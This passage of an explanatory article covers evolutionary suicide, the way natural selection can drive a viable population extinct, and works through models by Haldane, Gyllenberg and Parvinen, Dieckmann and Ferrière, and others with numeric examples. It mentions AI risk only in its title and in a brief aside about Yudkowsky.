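# Evolutionary suicide: how blind selection can destroy a population, and what that shows about AI risk

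## What does it mean for selection to destroy the population it acts on?

Evolutionary suicide is a process in which natural selection drives a viable population extinct. Individuals with a certain trait leave more offspring than those without it, so the trait spreads, and its spread pushes the population past the point where it can persist. This can happen without a drought, new predator or epidemic. Theorists in mathematical ecology have found the process in many models since the 1990s. It is closely related to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by grazing one more animal. Writers on AI risk have also taken an interest in it, because it is a disaster produced by a process without goals or foresight.

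The word "suicide" is a metaphor. No member of the population intends the outcome, and the individuals whose traits cause it reproduce more successfully than the others.

### Selection works on relative success

Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that the variation affects how well they survive and reproduce in their environment, and that their offspring inherit it. The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out these three conditions, and *Approaches to Macroevolution* (Jablonski 2017) restates them. Wherever all three hold, the types that leave more offspring make up a growing share of the population. None of the conditions concerns the population's size or prospects.

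Selection can change the proportions of two types in exactly the same way in a stable population and in a dying one. In *The Causes of Evolution* (1932), the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane measured the strength of selection by a ratio: for every *n* offspring that type A leaves, type B leaves (1 − *k*)*n*, where *k* is the coefficient of selection in favour of A. For example, two types of annual plant that do not interbreed might start in equal numbers, with *k* equal to 0.1. If every 100 plants of type A leave 100 offspring each generation, every 100 of type B leave 90, and after ten generations A outnumbers B by almost three to one. If both figures are halved, to 50 and 45, *k* is still 0.1 and A still outnumbers B by almost three to one after ten generations, but fewer than one plant remains for every thousand at the start.

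### Darwin's confidence and Haldane's correction

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin wrote, "Natural selection will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself," because selection acts only through the good of each individual (text at Darwin Online). Read strictly, the sentence covers the individual creature but not the species. Darwin also wrote that selection tends to make each creature only as perfect as the local inhabitants it struggles against, or slightly more so, regardless of what the species needs. Even so, as Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004) recount in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, evolutionary ecologists had until a few years earlier largely expected adaptation to make populations more viable.

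Haldane wrote in 1932 that most Darwinian arguments contain a latent fallacy, the assumption that natural selection will always make an organism fitter in its struggle with the environment. The assumption holds for a rare and scattered species, whose members struggle against other species and the weather. Once a species becomes fairly dense, its members compete with one another, and a trait that helps an individual can then prove, in Haldane's words, "ultimately disastrous for the species". He was thinking of animals that fight, but also of closely packed plants that compete for space.

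Haldane mentioned fossil animals whose enormous horns and spines appeared shortly before their extinction, but admitted that all such cases were somewhat uncertain. Pollen gave him stronger evidence. The stigma of a flower usually receives far more pollen grains than it has ovules to fertilise, because a plant that always has plenty of pollen ready leaves more descendants than a neighbour that produces less. Petals, scent and nectar also take more material than the extra pollen a plant would need for pollination by wind. But in a species that relies on insects, a plant that attracted none would fertilise hardly any others, since insects would have brought them other pollen first. Haldane compared this waste with armaments and tariffs, which absorb wealth that a nation might put to better use. He was extrapolating when he suggested that such waste could drive a species extinct, since the plant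 examples show only that the waste occurs.

Biologists went on explaining traits by their benefit to the species for another three decades, until the debate over group selection in the 1960s. Since then, as Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues (2007) note in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, it has been clear that selection among individuals or genes need not produce what is best for the population. The older view lacks a mechanism. A trait that helps everyone equally gives its bearer no advantage over rivals, and if it also burdens the bearer, individuals without it leave more offspring. According to *The Meaning of Death* (2011), a paper on cell suicide in single-celled parasites, groups can adapt as groups in exceptional circumstances, but competition between individuals usually destroys the common good that cooperation creates.

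The sex ratio is a good example, and Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in his essay *Evolving to Extinction* (2007), which brought the subject into writing on AI risk. Suppose that each mother on one side of a mountain bears two sons and two daughters, while each mother on the other side bears one son and three daughters. The second group will have 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren, but its sex ratio cannot last. Every child has one father and one mother, so where males are scarce, the average son leaves more offspring than the average daughter, and parents who bear extra sons have more grandchildren. Their descendants multiply until parents invest equally in the two sexes. Selection within the group therefore replaces the sex ratio that makes the group grow faster with one that makes it grow more slowly. Yudkowsky is best known for arguing that advanced AI could wipe out humanity,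 but the essay does not discuss AI. It closes with the extinction threats that humanity faces in general.

### Why the forest grows too tall

The standard example of selection that harms a population is a forest whose trees evolve to be taller. Dieckmann and Ferrière credit the reasoning to Haldane. A taller tree gets more sunlight and shades its neighbours, so selection raises the average height. But as trees put more of their energy into trunks, they have less for seed and may take longer to mature. The population becomes sparser or grows more slowly, and may eventually go extinct.

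An example with invented numbers shows why each increase in height can spread. Suppose every tree in a forest is 10 metres tall, captures 100 units of energy and spends 40 on wood, leaving 60 for seed. A mutant that grows to 11 metres overtops the others and captures 110 units. It spends 44 on wood and has 66 left for seed, so its type spreads. Once every tree is 11 metres tall, none overtops another, so each captures 100 units again, spends 44 on wood and has only 56 left for seed. A mutant of 12 metres would now have 62 left, but once its descendants have taken over, each tree has 52. Each increase benefits the first tree to grow taller but leaves every tree worse off once the whole forest has reached the same height. A single tree cannot do better by staying short, because the others would shade it.

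Ecologists call selection *frequency-dependent* when a type's advantage varies with how common it is in the population. In the forest, a tree 11 metres tall produces 66 units of seed among shorter trees but only 56 among trees of the same height. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a real case, the side-blotched lizard. Some males hold territories, some guard mates and some sneak matings. Territorial males do best where most males guard mates, guards do best among sneakers, and sneakers do best among territorial males. Which kind is fittest depends on which is common, so selection isn't improving the species towards any one of them.

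*Invasion fitness* quantifies such comparisons. The type that currently makes up the population is the resident, and a rare new type is a mutant. The mutant's invasion fitness is its long-term growth rate, while it is rare, in the environment the resident has created. A resident population at a steady size has a growth rate of zero, so a mutant with a positive rate can increase and, as the mathematician Mats Gyllenberg explains, may replace the resident. Invasion fitness doesn't predict how the mutant will fare once it is common, because the mutant itself then shapes the environment. The 11-metre tree has positive invasion fitness in a forest of 10-metre trees, but as its type spreads, it replaces the shorter neighbours that gave it an advantage.

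The *tragedy of the commons* is the same pattern, described with a focus on the shared resource. *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) defines it as consumers overexploiting a public good to their own loss, and treats evolutionary suicide as a close relative. In a forest, the shared resource is sunlight. Elsewhere it can be food. Selection sometimes favours individuals that consume more, which can degrade the local environment even if the number of consumers never rises (*Causes of maladaptation*, 2019). Haldane returned to this idea in 1939, warning that a species might become so efficient that it destroyed its food and starved (quoted by Rankin and colleagues). Space can also be a shared resource. Animals must win fights over territory to breed, but fighting takes time and energy and causes injuries, and the way the winners divide the land lowers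 the number of animals it can hold. Herders who see their pasture failing can agree on limits, but trees can't, and the future state of the forest has no effect on whether selection favours a taller mutant today.

The forest arithmetic leaves out an effect that often softens the harm. If seed becomes scarce and the trees stand further apart, each survivor gets more light and does better. Crowding holds back most populations, so a fall in numbers usually helps those that remain. In some populations, though, thinning makes matters worse. Animals may fail to find mates, or each may face a greater risk from predators because there are fewer others to share it. Ecologists call this an *Allee effect*, in which individuals do worse when their population is sparse. If the effect is strong enough, there is a threshold density below which the population keeps shrinking until it is extinct. How far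 selection can push a species toward extinction depends greatly on whether it has such a threshold.

### Four roads to extinction

Selection destroys a population when it drives it to extinction and the population would have survived if it had stopped evolving. The most familiar explanation of extinction is different: the population fails to adapt to a changing environment. For example, the climate warms, different trait values become favourable, and selection moves the population towards them too weakly or too late. Such a population would have died out even if it had stopped evolving. If it adapts in time, biologists call this evolutionary rescue. If it doesn't, *Evolution and the duration of a doomed population* (2017) reports from mathematical models that evolution hardly lengthens the time it survives.

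Real histories could combine the two. Dieckmann and Ferrière show how a change in the environment can eliminate the trait value at which evolution would have stopped, after which selection drives the population to extinction. A species can also go extinct because another species evolves. In one model they describe, a predator has to match its prey, as jaws must fit the size of what they catch, and it starves when the prey evolves too far from the match. The predator adapts more slowly as it becomes rare, because fewer births produce fewer useful mutations.

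Dieckmann and Ferrière distinguish three outcomes when a species' own evolution harms it, and they illustrate each with a model in which large individuals win contests but have fewer offspring or are less likely to survive. The mildest outcome is *evolutionary deterioration*, and the overgrown forest is an example. In a model by Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams, body size grows without limit if it helps enough in competition and reduces reproduction or survival little enough. The population shrinks as body size increases but never quite reaches zero. Such a population dies out by chance, perhaps in a hard winter or after a run of failed broods that a larger population would have survived.

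In *evolutionary collapse*, selection causes a population to shrink abruptly. Fabio Dercole and colleagues modelled a population that can settle at either a high or a low density. At high density, competition is intense and selection favours larger bodies. Once bodies reach a certain size, the population can no longer sustain the high density and falls to the low one. With fewer competitors, selection then favours smaller bodies, so the population may recover if no accident strikes while it is small.

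In *evolutionary suicide*, the population has no lower stable density to fall to. Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen built a model with an Allee effect, in which births fall off as the population thins. Selection increases body size up to a threshold, beyond which the population can't sustain itself at any density. Gyllenberg stresses that the population dies out from a relatively high density, so a large population isn't necessarily safe. The extinction is sudden on an evolutionary timescale, but the final decline still takes a while.

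Matsuda and Abrams described "runaway evolution to self-extinction" in 1994, before the current names were in use. Dieckmann and Ferrière credit the term "evolutionary suicide" to an article that Ferrière published in 2000, and "Darwinian extinction" followed in a 2003 paper by Colleen Webb. Some authors also use "suicide" for cases where a population deteriorates or collapses as it evolves and bad luck then wipes it out. In the strict sense, mutation and selection alone take the population across a boundary in its traits beyond which it cannot live. Close to that boundary, mutants that are viable only while the older type is abundant can spread, and as they multiply they displace the type they depend on.

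## How can a type that cannot survive alone take over?

A type that would die out alone can still spread among neighbours of another type, because selection compares it only with those neighbours. Gyllenberg and Parvinen's *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* (2001) showed that this can destroy even a very simple population with no age groups, separate patches or second species. Their example is the body-size model with an Allee effect outlined above.

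### A worked example

Suppose that every member of a population has body size *x* and that the population lives at density *N*. A rare mutant of size *y* appears. Its growth rate, births minus deaths per individual, is

*b*(*y*) × *N*/(1 + *N*) − *d* − *a*(*x* − *y*) × *N*

Here *b*(*y*) is the birth rate that an individual of size *y* would reach in a very dense population, and it peaks at a medium size. The fraction *N*/(1 + *N*) represents the Allee effect and is close to one in a crowded population and close to zero in a sparse one. The constant *d* is the ordinary death rate. The last term is the extra mortality from competition, and *a* gets smaller as the mutant gets larger relative to the residents. If the mutant is the same size as the residents, the formula gives the residents' own growth rate, which is zero when the population is steady.

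The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let *d* = 1, *b*(*x*) = 5 − *x*² and, for sizes that are close together, *a*(*x* − *y*) = 1 + 1.5(*x* − *y*). Size 0 is the most fertile, and positive numbers mean larger bodies. For the residents, births balance deaths when *bN* = (1 + *N*)². If *b* is above 4, this equation has two solutions. The higher is a stable density, to which the population returns after a small disturbance. The lower is the threshold below which the population dies out.

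| Body size *x* | Birth rate *b* | Stable density | Threshold density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 4.75 | 2.32 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 4.36 | 1.81 | 0.55 |
| 0.98 | 4.04 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| above 1 | below 4 | none | none |

As size increases, the stable density and the threshold approach each other, and they meet at size 1. Beyond that, deaths exceed births at every density. Selection still favours larger bodies throughout this increase. At size 0.5, for example, a mutant larger by 0.01 has about 0.007 fewer births but also about 0.035 fewer deaths from competition.

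Among residents of size 0.98, living at a density of about 1.22, a mutant of size 1.03 has 2.1646 births and 2.1283 deaths per unit of time, so its numbers grow at a rate of about 0.036. A population of only these mutants would shrink at every density, at a rate of at least 0.030. The mutant spreads because its neighbours are slightly smaller than it is and numerous enough to keep the population dense.

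As the mutants multiply, they remove both advantages. They bear fewer young than the residents, so the average birth rate falls as their share rises. With these numbers, the average drops below 4 once mutants make up about 39% of the population, and from then on no stable density exists. Both types then decline, but the residents decline faster, so the mutants' share keeps rising. The residents regain the advantage only when density has fallen to about 0.34, far below the level from which either type could recover. The mutants can therefore destroy the population without completely replacing the residents. *Evolutionary Suicide and Evolution of Dispersal in Structured Metapopulations* (Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2000) describes the same last step in a different model, where a mutant that cannot live alone pushes the resident population out of the range from which it would return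 to its steady state.

The outcome depends on how much size matters in competition. If 0.5 replaces 1.5 in the formula for *a*, the lost births outweigh the competitive gain before the population is in danger. Evolution then stops at a size of about 0.74, with a stable density of 1.94.

Competition has to depend on the residents' size as well as their number. More generally, according to Gyllenberg and Parvinen, the mutant's growth rate must depend explicitly on the residents' trait, and not only on the state of the environment they create. If only total density mattered, a mutant that could increase among residents at density 1.22 could also increase among its own kind at that density, so it could live alone. By the same reasoning, Gyllenberg and Parvinen ruled out suicide in a standard class of models in which individuals differ only in age. Parvinen and Dieckmann later found less obvious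 ways for a species to go extinct when selection always increases one fixed measure.

These models usually assume that offspring are copies of a single parent. Dieckmann and Ferrière tested whether sex changes the result by simulating a sexual population in which ten genes determine the competitive trait. It evolved to the edge and died out much as an asexual population would. When each gene had only two variants, individuals differed more. Some already lay beyond the edge and bred poorly, which reduced competition for the rest and let the population linger at the edge for a while before it died out.

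### Why a gradual decline is safe

In the worked example, the stable density is still 1 when body size reaches the edge, but it disappears just past the edge. Mathematicians call such a point a catastrophic bifurcation, or tipping point. Gyllenberg and colleagues proved that evolutionary suicide requires a tipping point in a population spread over many patches, and Gyllenberg and Parvinen extended the result to a wide class of models. If density shrinks smoothly to zero as the trait nears the edge, selection pushes the trait back from the edge.

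This is because hardly any residents are left near such an edge, so a mutant grows as it would in an empty habitat, increasing only if it can survive alone. A larger body helps win contests, but without rivals it only means fewer offspring.

Dieckmann and Ferrière give a short proof. Let the population be viable when its trait *x* is above a critical value *x*c. Near a smooth edge, its growth rate per individual has the form *r*[(*x* − *x*c) − *N*/*K*], where *r* and *K* are positive constants. The steady density is therefore *K*(*x* − *x*c), which falls to zero at the edge. The growth rate of a rare mutant with trait *y* has to meet two conditions:

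- Among residents exactly at the edge, density is zero, so the mutant grows at the rate *r*(*y* − *x*c).
- A mutant identical to the residents neither increases nor decreases, so its growth rate is zero when *y* = *x*.

Close to the edge, the mutant's growth rate is approximately a linear function of *y* and *x*, and the only linear function that meets both conditions is *r*(*y* − *x*). This is positive only if *y* is greater than *x*. Every mutant that can invade is therefore further from the edge than the residents, so evolution moves the population away from the edge.

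The result explains why runaway body size never quite kills the population in the 1994 model by Matsuda and Abrams, because the habitat can still support some animals at every finite size. Mathias and Kisdi later simulated individual animals and showed the final extinction happening by chance.

A tipping point can lead to evolutionary suicide only if selection moves the population towards it. The worked example has a second tipping point at size −1, where bodies are so small that the birth rate again falls to 4. The density also drops from 1 to nothing there, but selection favours larger bodies, so the population evolves away from that point.

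### Pathogens and predators

The proof assumes that a mutant has a definite growth rate in an empty population. Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, noticed that some standard models of disease break this assumption. With a sexually transmitted infection, hosts look for mates even when few are left, so each host has roughly the same number of contacts in a small population as in a large one. Herd animals are similar, because a shrinking herd occupies less ground. The chance of passing on the infection then depends on the fraction of hosts that are still uninfected, and with no hosts this fraction is zero divided by zero.

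As the hosts dwindle, the fraction approaches a definite value, and it isn't the value for a healthy population. A new strain with virulence *v* (the extra death rate it causes in infected hosts) grows at the rate

*β*(*v*) × *s* − *μ* − *v*

where *β* is its transmission rate, *s* the uninfected fraction and *μ* the hosts' ordinary death rate. The number of hosts can change *μ*, but *μ* is the same for every strain. A strain that transmits faster can therefore have an advantage right up to the point where the last hosts disappear, and the host population can decline to zero without any sudden drop.

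In one of Boldin and Kisdi's numerical examples, mild strains evolve higher virulence until it passes 1.18, at which point the host population has shrunk smoothly to nothing and the pathogen goes with it. In another, a very virulent pathogen becomes *milder* and destroys its host when virulence falls to 6. Hosts with the milder infection live longer and infect more of the others. Infection also makes some hosts sterile, so as it spreads, births drop below what the population needs. Boldin and Kisdi find this second case especially worrying for pathogens that jump to a new species, since they may start out unusually harmful and then evolve to be less so. (In the same example, a pathogen that starts out mild settles at a virulence of about 1, and both species survive.)

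The exception requires the contact rate to stay constant as density falls, which it can't do when only a few animals are left. If the contact rate falls to zero along with density, and the hosts have no Allee effect, suicide in the strict sense is no longer possible in Boldin and Kisdi's equations. But the pathogen may still make the host population so small that it dies out by chance.

Predators can also die out when their own evolution lets a competitor invade. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* (Hin and de Roos, 2019) models a predator whose young compete for food with the species that the adults hunt, as happens in many fish. It assumes that a body suited to one of these ways of feeding is worse at the other. Such a community can have two stable states. In one, adult predators keep their prey scarce, which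 leaves enough food for the young predators. In the other, the prey species eats so much of the shared food that young predators can't grow up.

If adults live only on prey, the model has an ordinary tipping point. Prey are scarce, so adults compete for them, and selection makes adults better hunters but makes the young worse at feeding. Eventually the young feed so poorly that the predator population collapses. Prey then become abundant and prevent the predators from returning.

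The result is different if adults can also eat the food of the young. The predators may then have eliminated the prey species, so hunting ability no longer benefits them, and selection reduces it in favour of better feeding by the young. The predators can still survive by themselves. But once they have almost lost the ability to hunt, the prey species can invade and outcompete them for the shared food. This tipping point depends on the prey species as well, so a model of only the predator and the shared food would not show the danger. In Hin and de Roos's model, enough cannibalism prevents both kinds of extinction. It prevents the second kind because adults that eat young of their own species still benefit from being able to hunt.

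### Prey that become too cautious

Gyllenberg and Parvinen simply assumed that sparse populations breed badly. Matsuda and Abrams had already found a threshold that arises from the way predators hunt, in a second model that they published in 1994. Vitale and Kisdi, in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, re-examined it. In the model, prey animals must spend time feeding in order to reproduce, and feeding exposes them to predators. The growth rate per animal is

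*B*(*c*) − *d* − *δn* − *cβp*/(1 + *cβhn*)

where *n* is the density of prey, *p* the density of predators and *c* the effort each animal puts into feeding. *B*(*c*) is the birth rate, which increases with effort, while *d* + *δn* is the death rate from causes other than predation. The last term is the death rate from predation, in which *β* measures how easily predators catch prey and *h* is the time a predator needs to deal with each catch.

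A predator doesn't hunt while it is eating, so the fraction of predators hunting at any moment is 1/(1 + *cβhn*). Each prey animal is fairly safe where prey are plentiful, because most predators are busy with a catch, but at high risk where prey are scarce, because most predators are hunting.

An animal that feeds less is harder to catch and may do better than its neighbours, even though it has fewer young. But if all the prey feed less, predators make fewer catches and spend more of their time hunting, which raises the risk for everyone. With one set of values from the original paper, which Vitale and Kisdi use again, the equation gives the following results:

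| Feeding effort | Prey density | Predators hunting | Death rate from predation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 11% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 29% | 0.26 |
| 1.58 | 0.71 | 47% | 0.34 |

Each animal takes fewer risks than its ancestors did, yet is more likely to be eaten. Selection favours still more caution at every effort in the table, and the population crashes when effort falls just below 1.58. A population that started at a much lower effort, between about 0.33 and 0.67, would survive. But one that evolves gradually from higher efforts can't get there, because it can't live at the efforts in between.

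The mutant's growth rate meets Gyllenberg and Parvinen's requirement because the mutant's exposure depends on its own effort, while the number of predators hunting depends on the residents' effort.

Matsuda and Abrams had shown the extinction through examples that used one formula for the birth rate. Vitale and Kisdi extended the analysis to any formula and proved that prey in this model can go extinct only by becoming more cautious. This extinction also can't happen if there are too few predators, or if predators need no time to handle their catch.

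The extinction also depends on the predators having something else to eat. The original model holds their number constant. If they eat only the evolving prey, their numbers fall when it becomes scarce, which removes the tipping point and makes evolutionary suicide impossible. Vitale and Kisdi examined the cases in between by adding an alternative prey species and varying how much the predator gains from eating the evolving one. In one example, the original route to extinction disappeared as soon as the predator gained even a little. Other abrupt extinctions occurred instead over a narrow range of gains, and beyond that range the evolving prey couldn't survive at any feeding effort. With other values, the original result held over a wide range of gains.

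In this second example, the evolving prey can also cause its own extinction indirectly. At first it supports so many predators that the alternative prey can't establish itself. As it becomes more cautious, predator numbers fall and the alternative prey moves in. The predators then have a second source of food, and the evolving prey eventually goes extinct.

### Staying at home and helping less

Movement between habitats can produce the same conflict between individual and population. Gyllenberg and colleagues modelled a species that lives in many separate patches. Catastrophes occasionally wipe out the population of a patch, and migrants from other patches recolonize it. Some migrants die on the way, so an individual may do better by staying, even though the species depends on those that leave.

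If catastrophes strike every patch at the same constant rate and local populations have no Allee effect, the species would decline gradually as its migration rate approached the limits of what it can survive, and selection keeps it away from those limits. Selection can drive the species extinct when small local populations are more likely to be wiped out than large ones. In one example, when 5% of migrants die on the way, evolution settles at a safe rate of migration. At 11%, that safe rate still exists, but if a population migrates somewhat less, selection reduces its migration further until it dies out. The safe rate disappears at about 11.75%, and at 12% selection always favours less migration until the species dies out, although the species could survive under these conditions if it stopped evolving.

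A local Allee effect, where a patch's population needs a minimum number of individuals to grow, can also lead to evolutionary suicide. In that case, *too few* catastrophes can be fatal. When catastrophes are rare, nearly every patch is full, so migrants gain little and selection almost eliminates migration. But a catastrophe still hits each patch eventually, and too few migrants then arrive to restart its population, so the patches are lost one after another.

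Altruism can fail in a similar way. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a model by Le Galliard and colleagues in which helping neighbours and moving around both reduce an individual's fitness. A very mobile population can survive only if its members help one another a good deal. But mobility also mixes relatives with strangers, so cheaters that help slightly less can spread while still receiving full help from others. Each new type helps a little less than the last, until there is too little help for the population to survive.

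In *Adaptive dynamics of cooperation may prevent the coexistence of defectors and cooperators*, Parvinen (2010) found a similar decline in a game where individuals contribute to a common pool, which is multiplied and shared among all participants. If the multiplier is low, selection keeps reducing contributions until the population falls below an Allee threshold and goes extinct. If it is higher, contributions settle at an intermediate level. Earlier work had treated contributing and not contributing as two fixed types and found they could coexist. The extinction appeared when Parvinen let contribution size evolve.

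Dieckmann and Ferrière conclude from the range of such models that evolutionary suicide doesn't depend on specially chosen assumptions. That seems right mathematically, but the models don't show how common it is, and in some of them selection usually helps the population. Parvinen and Brännström (2016), in *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, studied animals that compete for small sites, such as flies that lay their eggs in fruit. In the simplest version, only an animal with a site to itself can breed. Selection there leads individuals to settle only in empty sites, and a population whose size used to swing wildly becomes steady. Selection drove the population extinct only occasionally, and in most cases what was good for the individual also made the population more stable.

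### When partners damage each other

Two species that depend on each other can evolve in either direction. Most land plants give carbon to fungi in their roots and receive phosphorus and other minerals in return. Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, asked whether such a partnership could last without any way to choose good partners or punish bad ones. In their simulation, the plant is fully efficient at collecting carbon and the fungus at collecting phosphorus. Each collects the other nutrient less efficiently, and each grows by the amount of its scarcer nutrient. Each can give its partner some of the nutrient it collects best, or take some of that nutrient from its partner. Plant and fungus grow together for ten steps, and the larger ones then leave more offspring.

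Grasso and colleagues ran the simulation for 231 combinations of efficiencies, for up to 2,000 generations. In 66% of the combinations, a stable, mutually beneficial trade could evolve. In another 8%, the stable state shifted between mutual benefit and parasitism. In 25%, no stable trade existed and one or both species went extinct. A stable trade was always possible if neither partner was more than 75% efficient at collecting the resource the other specialised in, and never possible if either was at least 95% efficient. Partners that are nearly self-sufficient lose less by harming each other than partners that need each other.

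Even where a stable trade exists, a simulation may end in extinction, depending on where it starts. The dangerous region is where both partners take instead of giving. There, the fungus benefits from taking phosphorus even though it already has more than it can use, because phosphorus limits the plant's growth and a smaller plant takes less carbon from the fungus.

In the model, suppose that each partner is 80% efficient at collecting the other's speciality and that both start at size 1. If each gives away 10% of what it collects of its own speciality, both reach a size of about 613 after ten steps, compared with 357 if neither gives nor takes and 202 if each takes at a rate of 10%. If the fungus takes at 20% while the plant still takes at 10%, the fungus reaches about 246 but the plant reaches only 34. Fungi that take more therefore leave more offspring than other fungi, and the same holds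 for plants. Each side's taking makes it more worthwhile for the other to take, and the damage escalates until one or both can no longer grow.

Grasso and colleagues call this outcome Darwinian extinction. As in the body-size model, each step benefits the individual that takes it but harms what that individual lives on. But the researchers count a species as extinct when none of its members grows during a generation, and they don't follow a population as it shrinks. Their simulations therefore can't show whether the final decline would be sudden or gradual.

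## Can a process that maximizes something still end in extinction?

In the forest, height helps a tree only while its neighbours are shorter, so what counts as success changes as the forest evolves. Parvinen and Dieckmann showed in 2013 that selection can destroy a population even when it always increases one fixed measure, such as efficiency or growth rate.

### When selection maximizes a fixed measure

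Selection is *optimizing* when evolution always increases one fixed measure of the trait, whichever types are present. Suppose several types of consumer live on one food, and nothing else in their surroundings affects them. Type A breaks even, with births equal to deaths, at a food density of 10, and type B at 7. A population of A eats the food down to 10. Type B can grow at that density, so it spreads and eats the food down to 7, where A starves. A type that breaks even at 5 would then replace B. Selection maximizes the ability to live on little food, which makes food as scarce as possible. This result is called David Tilman's R* principle.

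Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, worked out when selection behaves like this. It must be possible to sum up each type *X* in one number, *ψ*(*X*), and each environment *E* in another, *φ*(*E*), so that *X* increases in *E* exactly when

*ψ*(*X*) + *φ*(*E*) > 0

In the example, *φ* is the food density and *ψ* is the negative of the food density at which a type breaks even. Type B breaks even at 7 and the food density in A's environment is 10, so B scores −7 + 10 = 3 there and spreads. The environment has to affect growth through a single dimension, even if it is complicated, so that an environment that is better for one type is better for all.

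When a resident population holds a steady size, the sum in the same formula is zero, so the quality of its environment equals −*ψ*(*X*). Every increase in *ψ* therefore lowers environmental quality by the same amount. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, call this a pessimisation principle: "in the end the worst attainable world remains", together with the type that can just cope with it.

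What selection maximizes depends on how crowding harms a population. Dieckmann and Ferrière give the example of an animal that starts to breed at age *x* and then has a birth rate of *x* − 1. Maturing later makes it more fertile but also more likely to die before it breeds. Suppose that young and adults both die at a rate of 0.1 when uncrowded. If crowding raises the death rate equally at all ages, selection maximizes the population's uncrowded growth rate, and the age at maturity evolves to about 3.1. If crowding kills only the young, selection maximizes a different quantity, and the age at maturity evolves to about 1.9. In both cases, selection favors the type that can withstand the highest death rate from crowding, and its numbers then grow until crowding causes that death rate.

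In many species, selection doesn't maximize any single measure. Among side-blotched lizards, each of the three kinds of male does best against one of the others, so no single scale can rank them. Dieckmann and Ferrière note that the conditions for optimizing selection are mathematically "infinitely rare", although textbook models often satisfy them. Extinction seems least likely when those conditions hold, because selection then always leaves the type that can survive in the worst conditions.

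### Consumers that become too efficient

Parvinen and Dieckmann's first model has a resource with density *N* and consumers with density *C*. With their parameter values, the densities change at these rates:

resource: *N* × [18*N*/(1 + *N*) − 1 − 8*N*] − *sNC*

consumers: *C* × [0.9*sN* − 0.1 − *mC*]

Here *s* is the harvesting intensity, which evolves, and *m* is the strength of direct competition between consumers, such as fighting. The resource has an Allee effect, so without consumers it settles at a density of 1 but dies out if it starts below 0.125.

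A rare mutant with intensity *s*′ grows faster than the residents by 0.9*N*(*s*′ − *s*). This difference is positive whenever *s*′ is greater than *s*, so selection always favours more intensive harvesting, which has no disadvantage for the individual in the model.

With strong direct competition (*m* = 6), the system collapses when a stable state meets an unstable one, as described in the previous section. At *s* = 3, the steady densities are about 0.67 for the resource and 0.29 for the consumers. At *s* = 4.283, they have fallen to about 0.29 and 0.17. Just above that intensity, no steady state remains and both species die out.

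Without direct competition (*m* = 0), both species die out once *s* exceeds about 0.2238. The limit is much lower because consumers that do not fight become far more numerous, with a density of about 4.5 shortly before extinction. At that density, even a small harvest by each consumer is enough in total to wipe out both species.

Parvinen and Dieckmann call selection optimizing only in the second case, where consumers do not compete directly. Food density is then the only feature of the environment that affects their growth. With direct competition, the number of rivals matters too, and the two quantities cannot be combined into one measure of how good the environment is. Suppose one environment has more food and more rivals (*N* = 0.5, *C* = 0.2) than another (*N* = 0.3, *C* = 0.1). The second is better for a consumer with *s* = 3 (growth of 0.11 against 0.05), but the first is better for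 one with *s* = 5 (0.95 against 0.65), because an intensive harvester gains more from extra food. More intensive harvesters still replace less intensive ones in both cases, so in a narrower sense selection maximizes *s* with or without direct competition.

In the version without competition, population cycles cause the extinction. The steady density of the resource is 1/(9*s*), so it falls as harvesting intensifies. While it is above 0.5, a small drop in the resource relieves crowding and speeds up growth, so the system returns to its steady state. Below 0.5, the Allee effect outweighs the relief from crowding, so a small drop slows growth and leads to a larger drop. The steady density falls to 0.5 when *s* reaches about 0.2222, and beyond that point the two species rise and fall in turn. Consumers multiply while food is plentiful and are still numerous when it has become scarce. At *s* =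 0.2238, the swings become so wide that the resource drops too low to recover, and the consumers starve.

Gyllenberg and Parvinen proved that, when the environment has only one dimension, a population cannot destroy itself through the collision of two steady states. The cycle can still lead to extinction, because a mutant spreads if the *average* food density over the whole cycle is high enough for it, but the population survives only if the *lowest* density is high enough. Just before extinction, the average food density is still about half of what it would be without consumers.

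### A population that grows too fast

In the model without direct competition, selection is still frequency-dependent, because a more intensive harvester gains more when food is plentiful. Parvinen and Dieckmann's second model removes even this. A population with density *x* has, in the next generation, the density

*s* × *x*² × e^(−*x*)

where *s* is a growth rate that evolves. The square represents an Allee effect, and the last factor represents crowding. If several types are present, each one's offspring are in proportion to its own *s*, while total density affects all of them equally. A type with *s* = 22 therefore leaves 10% more offspring than one with *s* = 20 in every generation, whether the population is dense or sparse and whichever type is more common. Haldane's coefficient of selection is constant here, and a higher *s* always wins.

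At first this helps the population. Between *s* = 3 and *s* = 6, its steady density rises from about 1.5 to 2.8, while the threshold below which it would die out falls from 0.62 to 0.20. But once *s* exceeds about 6.7, the population produces so many young in one generation that crowding cuts it back sharply in the next. It begins to alternate between high and low densities, and as *s* rises further, the fluctuations become chaotic.

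A density of 2 gives the largest possible next generation, and the largest generation leads to the deepest crash. The following table shows what happens from there:

| Growth rate *s* | Density now | Next generation | Generation after that | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3.25 | 2.46 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 2 | 8.12 | 0.294 | 0.072 |
| 19.63 | 2 | 10.63 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 25 | 2 | 13.5 | 0.006 | 0.042 |

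At *s* = 15, the population recovers from its crash, reaching densities of 0.97 and 5.34 in the next two generations. At *s* = 25, it falls to 0.006, then to 0.0009 in the next generation. The outcome changes at *s* of about 19.63, where the deepest crash takes the population exactly to the threshold. Raising *s* lowers the threshold, but it lowers the bottom of the crash much faster.

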